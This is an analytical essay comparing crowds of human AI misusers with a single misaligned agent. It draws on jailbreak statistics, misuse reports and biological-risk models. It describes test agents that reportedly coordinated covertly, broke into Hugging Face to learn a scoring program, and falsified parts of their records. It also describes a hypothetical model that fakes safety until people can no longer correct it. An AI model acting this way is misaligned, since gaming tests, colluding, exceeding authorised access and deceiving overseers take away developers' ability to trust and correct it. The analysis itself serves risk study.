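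Bacteria can also evolve resistance to a drug within days under some conditions, whereas developing a new antibiotic takes around ten years, according to *Spatial structure facilitates evolutionary rescue by drug resistance* (2025). Bacteria are divided among patients, and among organs within each patient, with some movement between them. The study concludes that such divisions can help a population survive a drug by evolving resistance. Misusers are divided among forums and private groups in a loosely similar way, so their separation may hamper them less than one would expect.

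The comparison has a serious weakness, though. A resistant bacterium automatically passes its mutation to its descendants, but a person who finds a way around a safeguard may keep it secret, sell it to one buyer, forget it or get arrested. The search therefore accumulates discoveries only to the extent that attackers share them.

Email spam is closer to the case in question, because people produce it. When filters began blocking messages with certain words, spammers misspelled the words or put them in images. When filters blocked known senders, spammers switched to new addresses. Nobody directed this. Spammers whose messages got through earned money and sent more, others copied them, and the rest changed their methods or gave up. Together, spammers varied their attempts, kept what worked and adjusted to each new filter, so they met the first four conditions for an adversarial optimizer. Email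 still works, though, because filters also improved and spammers need people to keep reading their mail.

### Attacks on AI safeguards

There is some direct evidence that crowds can get past the safeguards on AI models. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a crowd-sourced study that found more than 60,000 successful attacks. It also cites developers' figures showing that attackers given ten tries succeed about half the time, though this rate has been falling slowly.

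If the ten tries were independent and equally good, each would succeed about 7% of the time, and at least one of 100 tries would succeed 99.9% of the time. A crowd could then succeed by making many tries, without searching. But somebody who started with almost no chance and improved with every failure could also succeed half the time in ten tries, so the 50% success rate is compatible with both independent tries and a search. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know whether the tenth try is more likely to succeed than the first, and whether people who face a new model start with what worked on the previous one.

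The total of 60,000 is similarly ambiguous. It could include tens of thousands of different methods, or a few hundred that people repeated with small changes. A population that keeps finding new methods is much harder to defend against than one that reuses old ones, even if both produce the same number of successes.

### How far a real crowd resembles the model

The 63% figure assumes a million independent attempts, but real misusers copy one another. Suppose they use only 1,000 different methods, with 1,000 people using each, and a method works for either all of its users or none. If each method has one chance in a million of working, the chance that at least one of them works falls from 63% to about 0.1%. The study of crime forums suggests that real misusers are closer to this case, because most of them ran ready-made scripts and well-known schemes.

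Copying leaves the average number of successes in this example at one, but bunches them together. Almost always nobody succeeds, and very occasionally 1,000 people do at once. This supports the recoverability argument if defenders can stop all 1,000 with a single repair, but weakens it if the first wave does more damage than they can absorb. A first success can increase the number of attempts as well as their quality. Bostrom expects that after the first attack with an easily made nuclear bomb, more people would choose to carry one out, because everyone would know it was possible.

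Real tasks also give poorer feedback than a clicking safe. The forum novices who couldn't tell which part of their code had broken could try as often as they liked but learned little from each failure. False feedback is worse than none, because it leads people to build on a mistake. If someone has a 90% chance of judging each of ten steps correctly, the chance of judging all ten correctly is about 35%. If each judgement is no better than a coin toss, the chance is about 0.1%. A chatbot might raise these odds by explaining what went wrong, or lower them by confidently approving a step that has failed. AI's effect on misuse could depend as much on how well models diagnose mistakes as on what information they provide.

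The more important limit is that a misuser who gets past a safeguard still has to carry out the rest of the harmful task, and better attacks on safeguards help little if the rest is the hard part. Participants in the crowd-sourced study succeeded once a model did something it should have refused to do, and none of them had to get money out of a bank or grow a pathogen. Suppose that misusers get past a model's safeguards half the time, and that the rest of some very destructive task then succeeds once in ten million attempts. The overall chance of success is one in 20 million. If the crowd became so good at attacking models that the safeguards never stopped anyone, this chance would only double, to one in ten million.

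Misusers also want different things, so their discoveries add up only where their tasks overlap. A fraudster, a stalker and a would-be mass killer may all want a model to stop refusing them, and each can use a method another has found. But the fraudster will never work on the steps that only the killer needs. Suppose three steps of the ten-step task are common to many kinds of misuse, and the crowd has solved them. That cuts the killer's search a thousandfold, from ten billion combinations to ten million. A killer guessing blindly would still almost certainly fail, but one who could tell when each remaining step was right would need at most 70 more tries.

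## The view that a crowd of misusers is a different adversary from a single misaligned agent

People can share discoveries and build on them without becoming a single opponent. Carlsmith contrasted a leaking reactor, which does nothing to prevent the clean-up, with a misaligned agent, which would work against the clean-up. On an intermediate view, mass misuse falls between these two cases, because misusers search for gaps in society's defences but do so as a crowd, which lacks much of what makes a misaligned agent dangerous.

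The comparison below is a reconstruction. It counts many coordinated copies of one AI system as a single agent. The column about the agent is partly guesswork because it describes what a capable agent would probably be like.

| Feature | Crowd of misusers | Single misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Many, often in conflict | One, common to all copies |
| Memory | Partial leaks through forums, sales and copied tools | Potentially everything that any copy learns |
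| Timing | Somebody usually acts early | Can hide and wait until success is likely |
| Access to a developer's systems | Mostly from outside | May already run inside them |
| Correction | Individuals dodge it, and newcomers replace those who stop | The whole system may resist retraining or shutdown |
| Deterrence, arrest, infiltration | Members fear prison and can inform on each other | Police have nobody to arrest, and copies may have no reason to inform |

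Real cases are less tidy than this.

### Agents that found one another

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the closest case so far to many copies of an AI acting together against their developer's wishes, and it involved no human misuse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

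The most detailed count comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. On 8 July OpenAI began experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in the attack.

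That is 58% of the agents that used the board, but at most 3.5% of those launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. The 58% may understate how readily agents on the board joined in, because METR found that the vast majority of those using it on the afternoon of 11 July were taking part. The figures are approximate because METR had to read most of the material with AI tools that it calls often unreliable, and its datasets missed a small fraction of the activity.

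The agents started with different tasks rather than a common goal. Many of the tasks were impossible because of faults in the test, and all the agents could use a general way of getting a passing score. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. They also started without a shared memory. Copies of a model begin with the same training, but one copy doesn't automatically learn what another finds out while running, so these agents had to share information in writing, much as people on a forum do.

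The agents were much better at cooperating than people on crime forums, who seldom built on one another's technical work. Within a few hours of the first message on the agents' board, more than 50 agents had joined and were exchanging results. One became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task because the result would help the others, whereas a fraudster has no comparable reason to risk prison to help a stranger commit fraud.

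The 1,200 agents that found the board were a selected group, so their behavior does not show that copies of a model always cooperate. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to come across the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. This selection may also explain why there is no current evidence that any of the agents tried to report or stop the others.

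### Waiting for the right moment

A misaligned agent might behave well for as long as misbehaviour would get it caught. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a hypothetical model, Alex, that understands how its developers train and judge it. While people remain in control, Alex does best by deliberately appearing safe. Its developers would see a long record of good behaviour, but they could infer little from it about what Alex would do once people could no longer correct it.

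A crowd can't hold back until success is likely, as a single misaligned agent might. Suppose 1,000 people are willing and able to attempt some very destructive act, and each independently has a 1% chance of trying it in a given year. There will be about ten attempts a year, and the chance of a year with none is about 1 in 23,000. The large numbers that make it likely someone will eventually succeed also make it likely that someone will act too soon. If each early attempt has only a 1% chance of succeeding, there is a 90% chance that all ten fail, giving defenders ten warnings. An agent that waited until it had a 90% chance of success would probably give them no such warning.

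This is perhaps the best argument for treating the crowd as the easier adversary, but it holds only if defenders notice the failures and the early attempts are poorly executed. Attackers also learn from their failures, as does anyone they tell. If they learn more than defenders do, later attempts will be more dangerous than the first.

Not every misaligned agent can wait, either. Developers replace models often, so an agent that expects a successor with different goals may have to act before it is replaced. An agent may also be bad at hiding. The agents in the July incident worked in test runs that lasted days, and they acted openly on a board that investigators could later read. But they did study how to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small.

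### Inside the building

Most misusers reach an AI company's systems from outside, as customers or with access stolen from customers, while an AI agent working for its developer starts inside. OpenAI reports that the models in the July incident compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that unsanctioned coordination among agents could give them a lasting foothold inside a developer, deeply compromise its security, or pass harmful tendencies on to later models, even if the models mostly don't plan far ahead.

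Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or possibly a group, who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released and tried more than a dozen ways to reach it, all of which failed. The attacker did steal other companies' access to existing models, which was enough to continue the attacks at those companies' expense.

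One successful theft of an unreleased model's parameters would have changed the comparison a good deal, since the thief could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. An employee could copy the parameters without breaking in. Human adversaries can apply for jobs at AI companies, so a crowd isn't always outside, but very few of a million misusers work at one, whereas every copy of a model that a company uses for its own research is already inside.

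### Arrest and the off switch

Human misusers have names and addresses that can be traced, which gives police a starting point for an arrest. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to Chinese-speaking operators probably living in Changsha and identified two of them as undergraduates. One was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company. In another case, a French-speaking thief had exposed the address of his own server. Anthropic banned accounts in both cases and also alerted the authorities in the second.

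The threat of arrest should hamper a search more than a single crime, because searching takes repeated tries. If each try carries a 5% chance of arrest, a person has a 36% chance of remaining free after 20 tries and less than a 1% chance after 100. Sharing findings weakens this protection, because someone else can continue where the arrested person stopped. Practising in private also weakens it, as the group in Changsha did when it tested its attacks on laboratory copies of security products, where a failed attempt alerted nobody. Misusers who experiment with an open-weight model on their own computers have the same advantage.

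Police can also plant an informer in a group of misusers or offer a member a lighter sentence. Neither works on a model, but its developers can run it in a thousand staged situations and watch what it does, which police cannot do with a suspect. However, the model might recognise the staging, as Ofria's digital organisms in effect did when they stopped replicating in the test environment.

In other respects the crowd is harder to deal with. A developer can shut down its own servers if it notices in time that they are running a misaligned agent and the agent hasn't copied itself elsewhere. It can't shut down a million people, and a misuser it bans can open another account or download an open-weight model. Some misusers work through other people's accounts. One hacktivist in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think-tanks entirely on stolen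 access, so his activity appeared under other people's names. To cut off someone like him, a company first has to distinguish him from the customers whose access he stole.

People can also do things that software can't easily do, such as sign a lease, carry a package or be someone's trusted colleague for ten years. The covert propaganda cases Anthropic describes show how much this can matter. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but most of the content attracted little visible interest. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce material for a radio station with staff, a frequency and a daily audience. On a six-step scale of reach, Anthropic rated the website network two and the radio operation four. More generally, it found that the operations with the widest genuine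 reach distributed their material through state media.

A misaligned agent could hire people to do such things, or deceive them into it. It could perhaps pass for a person on paper, since one criminal's automated system was already creating accounts that passed identity checks. But each human helper might become suspicious, whereas a misuser already has a body and a legal identity.

Misusers also differ more from one another than copies of a model do. If a defence stops one copy in a given situation, it will probably stop other copies in the same situation. A defence that stops 95% of a million misusers still leaves 50,000, who will tend to be people doing something the defence wasn't built for. Copies can diverge too, because companies adapt the same model for different work, but people begin with different skills, jobs, languages and grudges.

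That variety also leads misusers to work against each other. Anthropic describes a group that sold discounted access to Claude, secretly supplied a different model, and stole its customers' login details to sell to other dealers. The French agency's fake news sites backed opposite political sides depending on who was paying. Copies of a single misaligned agent would be unlikely to work against each other in these ways.

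### States and organised groups

Some misusers belong to organisations, so comparing only a loose crowd with a single machine is misleading. An intelligence service can pursue one aim for years, keep records that outlast its staff, wait for the right moment, and pay somebody to take a job at an AI company. It has most of the features the table lists for the agent, as well as staff with bodies and legal identities. Its officers face little risk of arrest at home, though their government may fear retaliation.

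An organisation is still less unified than a single agent, because its members quarrel, leak, take bribes and change sides, and its leaders may not know what their own people have found out. Many groups are only partly organised. Anthropic investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. The affiliates had their own tools and working habits, but Anthropic judged from their methods and aims that they were parts of one operation. Such a group can try several approaches at once, as a crowd does, while keeping what it steals for a common purpose.

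If organised groups are the main danger, the number of misusers matters less than it seems. A hundred thousand more romance scammers wouldn't help a spy agency search for weaknesses in a government network, though they might help it hide. According to Anthropic, investigators can no longer infer who is behind an attack from its sophistication, because lone operators now run campaigns that once needed a skilled team. A state group can therefore pass for an ordinary criminal, at least for a while. State groups can also buy goods from the crowd, such as stolen access to models.

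### Handing the work to an AI agent

The most serious objection to the intermediate view is that its comparison is going out of date. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the speaker argues for dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As AI systems change from tools into agents, people will misuse them by telling them to do something on their own. A misused agent and a misaligned one would then behave identically in many ways, differing only in "the very first bit", where the goal comes from.

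The first large documented case came in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and divides the labour roughly as follows:

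| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the targets' systems, several at a time | Almost nothing |
| Breaking in | Found weaknesses and prepared attacks | Whether to go ahead |
| Moving further in | Collected and tested passwords and other credentials | Whether to enter the most sensitive systems |
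| Taking data | Extracted it and sorted it by intelligence value | What to take and keep |
| Record-keeping | Documented each step | Who would take over the access |

The human decisions were few and quick. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. At those rates, one person could in principle run at least six such operations at once. The number of attempts can therefore grow much faster than the number of misusers, although one person's attempts with the same tools are likely to resemble each other.

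Claude also kept records that let an operation resume after several days, or pass from one operator to another, without anyone reconstructing what had happened. Most forum users lacked this kind of retention. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, claiming for example to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything before building on it.

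GTG-1002 was an extreme case. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, gave the group the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale, even though it used no more hacking techniques than dozens of medium-risk actors did. The group stood out for how it had organised Claude to chain the techniques together.

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The hacktivist with the stolen access worked alone and got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations and other targets that Anthropic tracked. The group in Changsha had agents searching around the clock for unknown flaws in network equipment. The agents proposed possible flaws, wrote attacks, tested them in a laboratory, revised the ones that failed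 and kept the ones that worked. In one month this produced more than a dozen possible discoveries. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used agents to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to rebuild any detected malware until the products no longer caught it.

Both groups meet the first four conditions for an adversarial optimizer without a crowd. Most forum users shared too little to run a search together, but a small group with capable agents can now run one privately.

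Anthropic adds, however, that people still choose the targets, turn the stolen material into money and review the results. It also says more autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more damage, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. None of the hacking operations relied on a technique entirely new to defenders, though the individual flaws they exploited could be new, as they were in Changsha.

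Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable and novel it had found, and says they aren't typical misuse, so they show what some misusers can do but not how many do it. Anthropic sees only what happens on its own models and describes only the people it caught, so more careful attackers may be missing. It also has a commercial interest in one of its conclusions, that defenders should use AI more. The misuse involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its more capable Fable and Mythos classes, except in one case where someone illicitly copied a model's abilities.

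Agents close some of the gap between a crowd of misusers and a single misaligned agent. They give a misuser a better memory and let one person do the work of a team without tiring. But they don't give a fraudster and a spy the same goals, or put either of them inside an AI company. Anthropic shut GTG-1002 out by closing accounts over about ten days, and reports no attempt by the agents to prevent it. The "very first bit" also matters more for recoverability than the talk suggests. An agent told to copy a ministry's mail might use the same techniques as an agent trying to escape human control, but its task ends once it has the mail.

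### Many users of one model

If a million people ask the same model for help, they may get much the same help, which would make their attempts less independent than those of a crowd. Suppose a harmful task has one step that no misuser can work out alone, and any given model has a 30% chance of explaining it correctly. If they all use one model, the chance that anyone gets past the step is 30%, however many people try. If they use ten models whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one model explains the step correctly is 97%. For a step like this, the number of different models matters much more than the number of people.

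The models' mistakes are probably not independent, because companies train their models on similar data with similar methods, and a model copied from another is likely to inherit its mistakes. The real figure for ten models would be between 30% and 97%.

Anthropic's report found signs of similarity among misusers who had no connection with one another. A hacktivist, ShinyHunters affiliates and Russian spies all used agents in much the same way to run campaigns against many victims. The model may not be the only reason for the similarity, because several groups in the report used publicly available attack software that automates the same sequence of steps. In one propaganda operation, people worked from a common set of instructions without needing to coordinate or even know each other.

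The figures on banned accounts don't show whether attempts at misuse tend to fail together, which is the kind of correlation that matters here. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed, 560 used Claude to develop malware, but all the accounts together used it for 482 different sub-techniques. The malware may have had little in common, and people using different techniques can still fail together if Claude misled them about the same system. To find out, researchers would have to compare the mistakes of many users attempting the same task, with one model and with several.

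When misusers copy the same method or rely on the same model, their successes cluster. If the model is commercial, a single change by the company can make misuse harder for everyone who depends on it. But the release of a new model can also make a method work for a great many people in the same week, and if the model is open-weight, nobody can take the new ability back.

A shared model also influences what the crowd tries. Anthropic says that operators often give an agent a general aim, such as finding valuable data, and let it decide how to proceed, without understanding the victim's systems themselves. The model therefore increasingly chooses what to try next. If thousands of operators delegate in this way, the options they explore will reflect the habits of one model more than the differences among the people using it.

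There may be no single answer to whose goal such a search serves. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, imagines a man called Bob considering an AI system to plan his business strategy. The system would make his business thrive, but he suspects that such systems will control everything in a few hundred years. He adopts it anyway, as do many others, and the future is eventually worthless. Grace argues that this outcome, which neither Bob nor the machines could have produced alone, would be both misuse, because Bob chose it knowingly, and misalignment, because the machines' values won.

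Bob is a businessman, but a fraudster could reason the same way. Suppose an agent is very good at running frauds and secretly keeps part of the proceeds to buy itself computing power. A fraudster who noticed might still keep the agent if he earned more with it than with one that didn't steal from him. Others would copy him, and thousands of people with different aims would be selecting for agents with the same goal. Through these people, the agents would have the bodies and legal identities they lack on their own, and the crowd would have something close to a common goal. This goes well beyond the GTG-1002 case, where people picked the victims and decided what to do with the stolen data.

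## Whether the best attackers or the typical ones set the danger

Two people can give the same agent the same order and get very different results, depending on how well they understand what it is doing. Whether those differences matter depends on the harm. Losses from ordinary fraud add up, so a bank worries mostly about the thousands of typical fraudsters who each take a little. But a pathogen that spreads by itself only has to be released once. When one success is enough, a crowd of a million people is as dangerous as its most capable member, even if everyone else would fail.

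### The best of a million

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few extreme members account for much of the total. The simplest kind is a power law, so suppose the share of attackers with skill above *x* is *x*^(−*a*), for any *x* of at least 1. If *a* is 2, a quarter of attackers have skill above 2, one in 100 above 10, and one in 10,000 above 100. Skill here must be measured by something that can vary this much between people, such as the number of serious software flaws a person could find in a year.

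In a crowd of *N* attackers, the expected number with skill above *x* is *N* × *x*^(−*a*). That number falls to one at *x* = *N*^(1/*a*), which is therefore roughly the best attacker's skill. With *a* = 2, the best of 100 attackers has a skill of about 10, and the best of a million about 1,000. These figures are rough because the best attacker's skill depends partly on chance. The chance that somebody in a large crowd exceeds *N*^(1/*a*) is about 63%, by the same calculation as for the million strangers at the combination lock.

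Height is very different because it roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The last column below assumes that men's heights average 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm.

| Number of people | Best skill if *a* = 2 | Best skill if *a* = 4 | Tallest man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 | 191 cm |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 201 cm |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 208 cm |

The tallest man in a million is only 17 cm taller than the tallest in a hundred. If skill at attacking were distributed like height, the best attacker in a million would be only slightly more dangerous than the best in a hundred. But under the power law with *a* = 2, every tenfold increase in the crowd multiplies the best attacker's skill by about 3.2, however large the crowd already is.

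Even so, the best attackers needn't do most of the damage when damage adds up across attackers. The top 1% have only about 10% of the total skill if *a* = 2, but about two-thirds of it if *a* = 1.1. The evidence on misusers described below is too limited to estimate *a*.

*N* should also count only the people who would attempt the harm in question. Suppose 1,000 of a million misusers would try to kill on a large scale, and they are no more or less skilled than the rest. Then *N* is 1,000 rather than a million, and the best of them has a skill of about 32 instead of 1,000.

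### More people, same experts

The formula assumes that newcomers come from the same distribution as the people already in the crowd, which is probably false when wider access to AI brings them in. The most skilled hackers had tools, training and capable colleagues long before chatbots existed, so the people a chatbot brings in are mostly those who could do little without one. Adding them increases *N* without extending the upper tail of skill.

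Suppose 10,000 people were already attacking computers, with *a* = 2, so that the best of them had a skill of about 100. A new model attracts 990,000 more. If the newcomers' skill were distributed like the first group's, the best attacker's skill would rise to about 1,000. But if high skill is much rarer among the newcomers, with *a* = 4, there is only about a 1% chance that even one of them is above 100, so the best attacker is almost certainly the same person as before, even though the group is a hundred times larger.

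This is a good reason not to infer much about the worst attacks from the number of people who use AI. But a model also changes what those people can do. ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports* quotes McArdle, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, who thinks AI helps attackers at every level advance faster. A complete novice can produce reasonably good malware, and a skilled attacker can master more advanced malware sooner.

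The effect of such a step up depends on how much skill it adds at each level. Take a million attackers with *a* = 2 and a task that requires a skill of 100, which 100 of them can do. If a model adds 10 points to everybody's skill, about 123 people can do it. If the model doubles everybody's skill, 400 can. For an easier task that requires a skill of 11, adding 10 points raises the number who can do it from about 8,000 to all million. A tool that gives everyone the same fixed help could therefore make easy crimes far more common and leave the hardest ones almost as rare as they were. A tool that multiplies skill is more worrying for harms where one success is enough, because the most skilled people gain most from it.

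### Who gets to the end of a long chain

Biological weapons are the usual example of a harm where one success might be enough. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, ask whether the greater risk comes from the many people with few resources or the few with great power. They model an attack as a chain of steps, from the first intention to a biological event, all of which an actor has to complete.

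The model in *Who Should We Fear More* assumes that actors' power follows a power law, so weak actors far outnumber strong ones. The chance of getting through any one step rises with power along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near zero for the weakest actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty. Each step is independent of the others. The paper concludes that if an event did happen, a very powerful actor would still be the likeliest culprit. As the number of steps falls, however, weaker actors can quickly become the likelier source.

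A simplified example with invented figures shows why. A million weak actors and 100 strong ones each make one attempt. Weak actors have a 10% chance of getting through any step, and strong actors have a 90% chance.

| Steps | Weak actors who succeed | Strong actors who succeed | Weak actors' share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 73 | 93% |
| 4 | 100 | 66 | 60% |
| 5 | 10 | 59 | 14% |
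| 6 | 1 | 53 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 35 | Almost none |

Strong actors' greater skill improves their odds at every step, while weak actors' greater numbers help only at the start. Going from six steps to four barely changes how many strong actors succeed, but it multiplies the weak actors' successes by 100. A new tool that removes a step or two, or a company that sells a finished piece of the work, can therefore change who is dangerous without making anyone more skilled.

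The model's conclusion is about who would be responsible if an event occurred, not how likely an event is. A state that could easily complete the chain may not want to start it.

Real steps also differ in difficulty, and *Who Should We Fear More* finds that the hardest one is the main limit on success. Suppose someone has a 90% chance at each of nine steps and a 0.1% chance at a tenth. Their chance of completing all ten is about 0.04%. A model that made the nine easier steps certain would raise it only to 0.1%. Raising the hard step to 10% instead would make success a hundred times as likely. Tests of how well a chatbot helps with most of a task can therefore overstate or understate the danger if they leave out the hardest step.

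Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that the hardest step in creating a dangerous new organism is finding out how it will spread in the world. He estimates that this is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps, because nobody can work it out from the organism's design. He thinks AI cannot remove the difficulty, since the missing information is in the environment. He concludes that only a well-resourced group that set out to do harm could produce a new organism capable of global catastrophe. He recommends that governments look for the large research programmes this requires and focus less on controlling everyone's access to biotechnology.

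Montague presents this as a reply to Sandberg and Nelson, whom he describes as arguing that weak actors together make up most of the danger. Their abstract supports that only for short chains, so he is closer to them than he suggests. His own estimate of the difficulty comes from theory, and he notes at the start that there is no empirical data. A reader who thought the hard step was ten thousand times easier than he does could accept the rest of his reasoning and still worry about the many weak actors.

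The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* takes the opposite view. It attributes the rarity and weakness of past bioterrorism mostly to technological limits. It argues that most of the risk comes from the many people and groups who would want to cause a catastrophe if they had the means, which AI could make much easier to get. Nelson seems to have kept her original emphasis. Al Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article by her and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the American agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction, which complains that attention to the lone terrorist with a virus has left states and terrorist groups under-examined. Both views could be right at different times, because the post is about a future in which the chain of steps to an attack has become short, while the threat from states doesn't depend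 on that.

### What an expert would have thought of anyway

The mix of attackers also affects which information is dangerous to spread. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) considers a dangerous insight that a competent person could easily rediscover. Publishing it does little harm if the only likely misusers are a few sophisticated groups, since they probably know it already and defenders can use it. But if there are many unsophisticated misusers, publishing it is risky because many of them would never have found it alone.

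Suppose 90% of experts would think of the insight by themselves, but only 1% of novices would. Publishing the insight would then reveal it to one of ten hostile experts and 9,900 of 10,000 hostile novices.

People often defend a chatbot's answer to a dangerous question by pointing out that the answer was already in a library. By the reasoning of Lewis and colleagues, that defence is reasonable if the worry is a state laboratory but poor if the worry is a crowd of amateurs. The danger from amateurs also depends on what else they lack. Lewis and colleagues point out that only state-like actors could obtain nuclear weapons even if everybody had perfect knowledge, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. If a task needs several pieces of information, they consider the hardest one to discover the most hazardous, and it may be practical know-how instead of a published result.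 They add that information can sometimes substitute for money, equipment or other things a misuser lacks, which makes it more hazardous still.

### The 832 banned accounts

AI companies can see what their customers ask for, so they have better evidence on hacking than anyone has on biology. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The company chose these from a larger group of banned accounts because it had enough detail to identify their techniques. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, which gave them 13,873 observations.

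Guru and colleagues then scored each account from 0 to 100 on how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential damage. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. They added the scores instead, so that someone with working malware but no known victim would still count as a concern. They acknowledge that, as a result, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

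The median account used Claude for 16 distinct techniques, a range that Guru and colleagues say might have indicated a mature, well-resourced operation five years earlier. Skill made little difference to the range. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports an average of about 16 techniques for the least skilled people and about 20 for the most skilled.

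Skill was also a weak guide to risk. Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the risk score to avoid counting it twice, and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the remaining score, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques had a similar correlation, at 0.27, and people who used the ordinary chat window were about as risky as those who used coding agents. The best single marker of risk was using Claude to move between machines inside a network after breaking in. Only 54 accounts did this, and they averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

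Anthropic takes all this as evidence that AI now does advanced work for people who couldn't do it themselves. The data fit that reading, but also less dramatic ones. The count of techniques includes any that people attempted, even badly, so a novice could reach 16. There is also no comparable count from before AI.

The way Anthropic chose the accounts may have weakened the link between skill and risk. If a company notices only accounts where the person is unusually skilled or the activity is unusually harmful, it will miss unskilled people who do nothing very harmful. The unskilled people in its sample will then be riskier on average than unskilled misusers in general. As a result, skill could matter a good deal among all misusers but very little among those Anthropic banned.

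The scale would also hide a heavy tail in damage. The average score is 46.8 and the maximum is 100, so no account can score much more than twice the average. GTG-1002, the espionage group with the maximum score, could have done a thousand times as much damage as the typical account, and the scores would be the same.

### A riskier second half

Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1%. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, but people used Claude somewhat less to prepare attacks and more to carry them out. For example, searches for user accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues report that people of low and moderate skill, as well as specialists, took part in this shift.

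They concede that better detection may account for some of the rise. To explain all of it, detection would have to have made accounts of medium or higher risk about 2.5 times as likely as before to enter the sample, relative to low-risk accounts. That is a large change for one year, though a company working to find its most dangerous users might achieve some of it. The shift in what people asked for is better evidence that behaviour changed, because it doesn't depend on the scoring, but it comes from the same selected accounts.

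Like Anthropic's other reports, the study covers only the company's own customers, and here Anthropic also designed the score.

### Logs that hackers left exposed

Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, studied hackers' own AI prompts and came to a different conclusion about skill. AI coding tools keep records of their users' prompts. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), some hackers accidentally left these records exposed online, and Talos collected them from machines running several AI companies' products.

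Cisco Talos concluded that a person's existing skill largely determines what AI adds. Unsophisticated users could assemble malicious tools that technically worked, but these did little and their makers couldn't improve them. Skilled users built things that surprised the researchers, including pipelines for finding unreported flaws. One private toolkit ran whole operations unattended over several months and broke into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. Most users got the models to comply, so refusals explain only a little of the difference.

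The individual cases are more mixed than this summary. One man with little understanding of programming used a model to build a tool for knocking websites offline. He appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could run it, but he depended on the model for every repair, and it helped him less and less. Another user had an AI agent try about 1.9 million passwords against a website, and none worked. Talos rated this user a junior-to-intermediate security tester, and some of the user's work may have been authorised.

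Other people were good at one part of the job and poor at another. A French-speaking operator knew how to run an intrusion but was a novice-to-intermediate programmer. With AI he turned published research on a known flaw into an automated system, gave it a list of 9,180 computers and collected data from 54 of them, or about 0.6%. Someone else understood bulk email very well and left nearly all the programming to AI. Talos judged that AI had significantly expanded what he could do. But the system AI built for him failed a standard authentication check throughout the recorded period, until Gmail began to limit his messages. The model also spent much of its time repairing its own earlier work.

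People who are strong in one skill and weak in another complicate the objection that the ablest attackers already had the tools they needed. Suppose the quality of an attack is the attacker's operating skill multiplied by their programming skill. An operator with scores of 9 and 1 gets 9, a novice with 1 and 1 gets 1, and an expert with 9 and 9 gets 81. If AI raises everyone's programming score to at least 5, the operator gets 45 and the novice 5, while the expert stays at 81. For a crime that requires 40, the number of capable people rises from one to two, and the new one is the operator, who had lacked only programming skill. The best attacks could also improve in this way if a brilliant specialist had been missing one ordinary skill.

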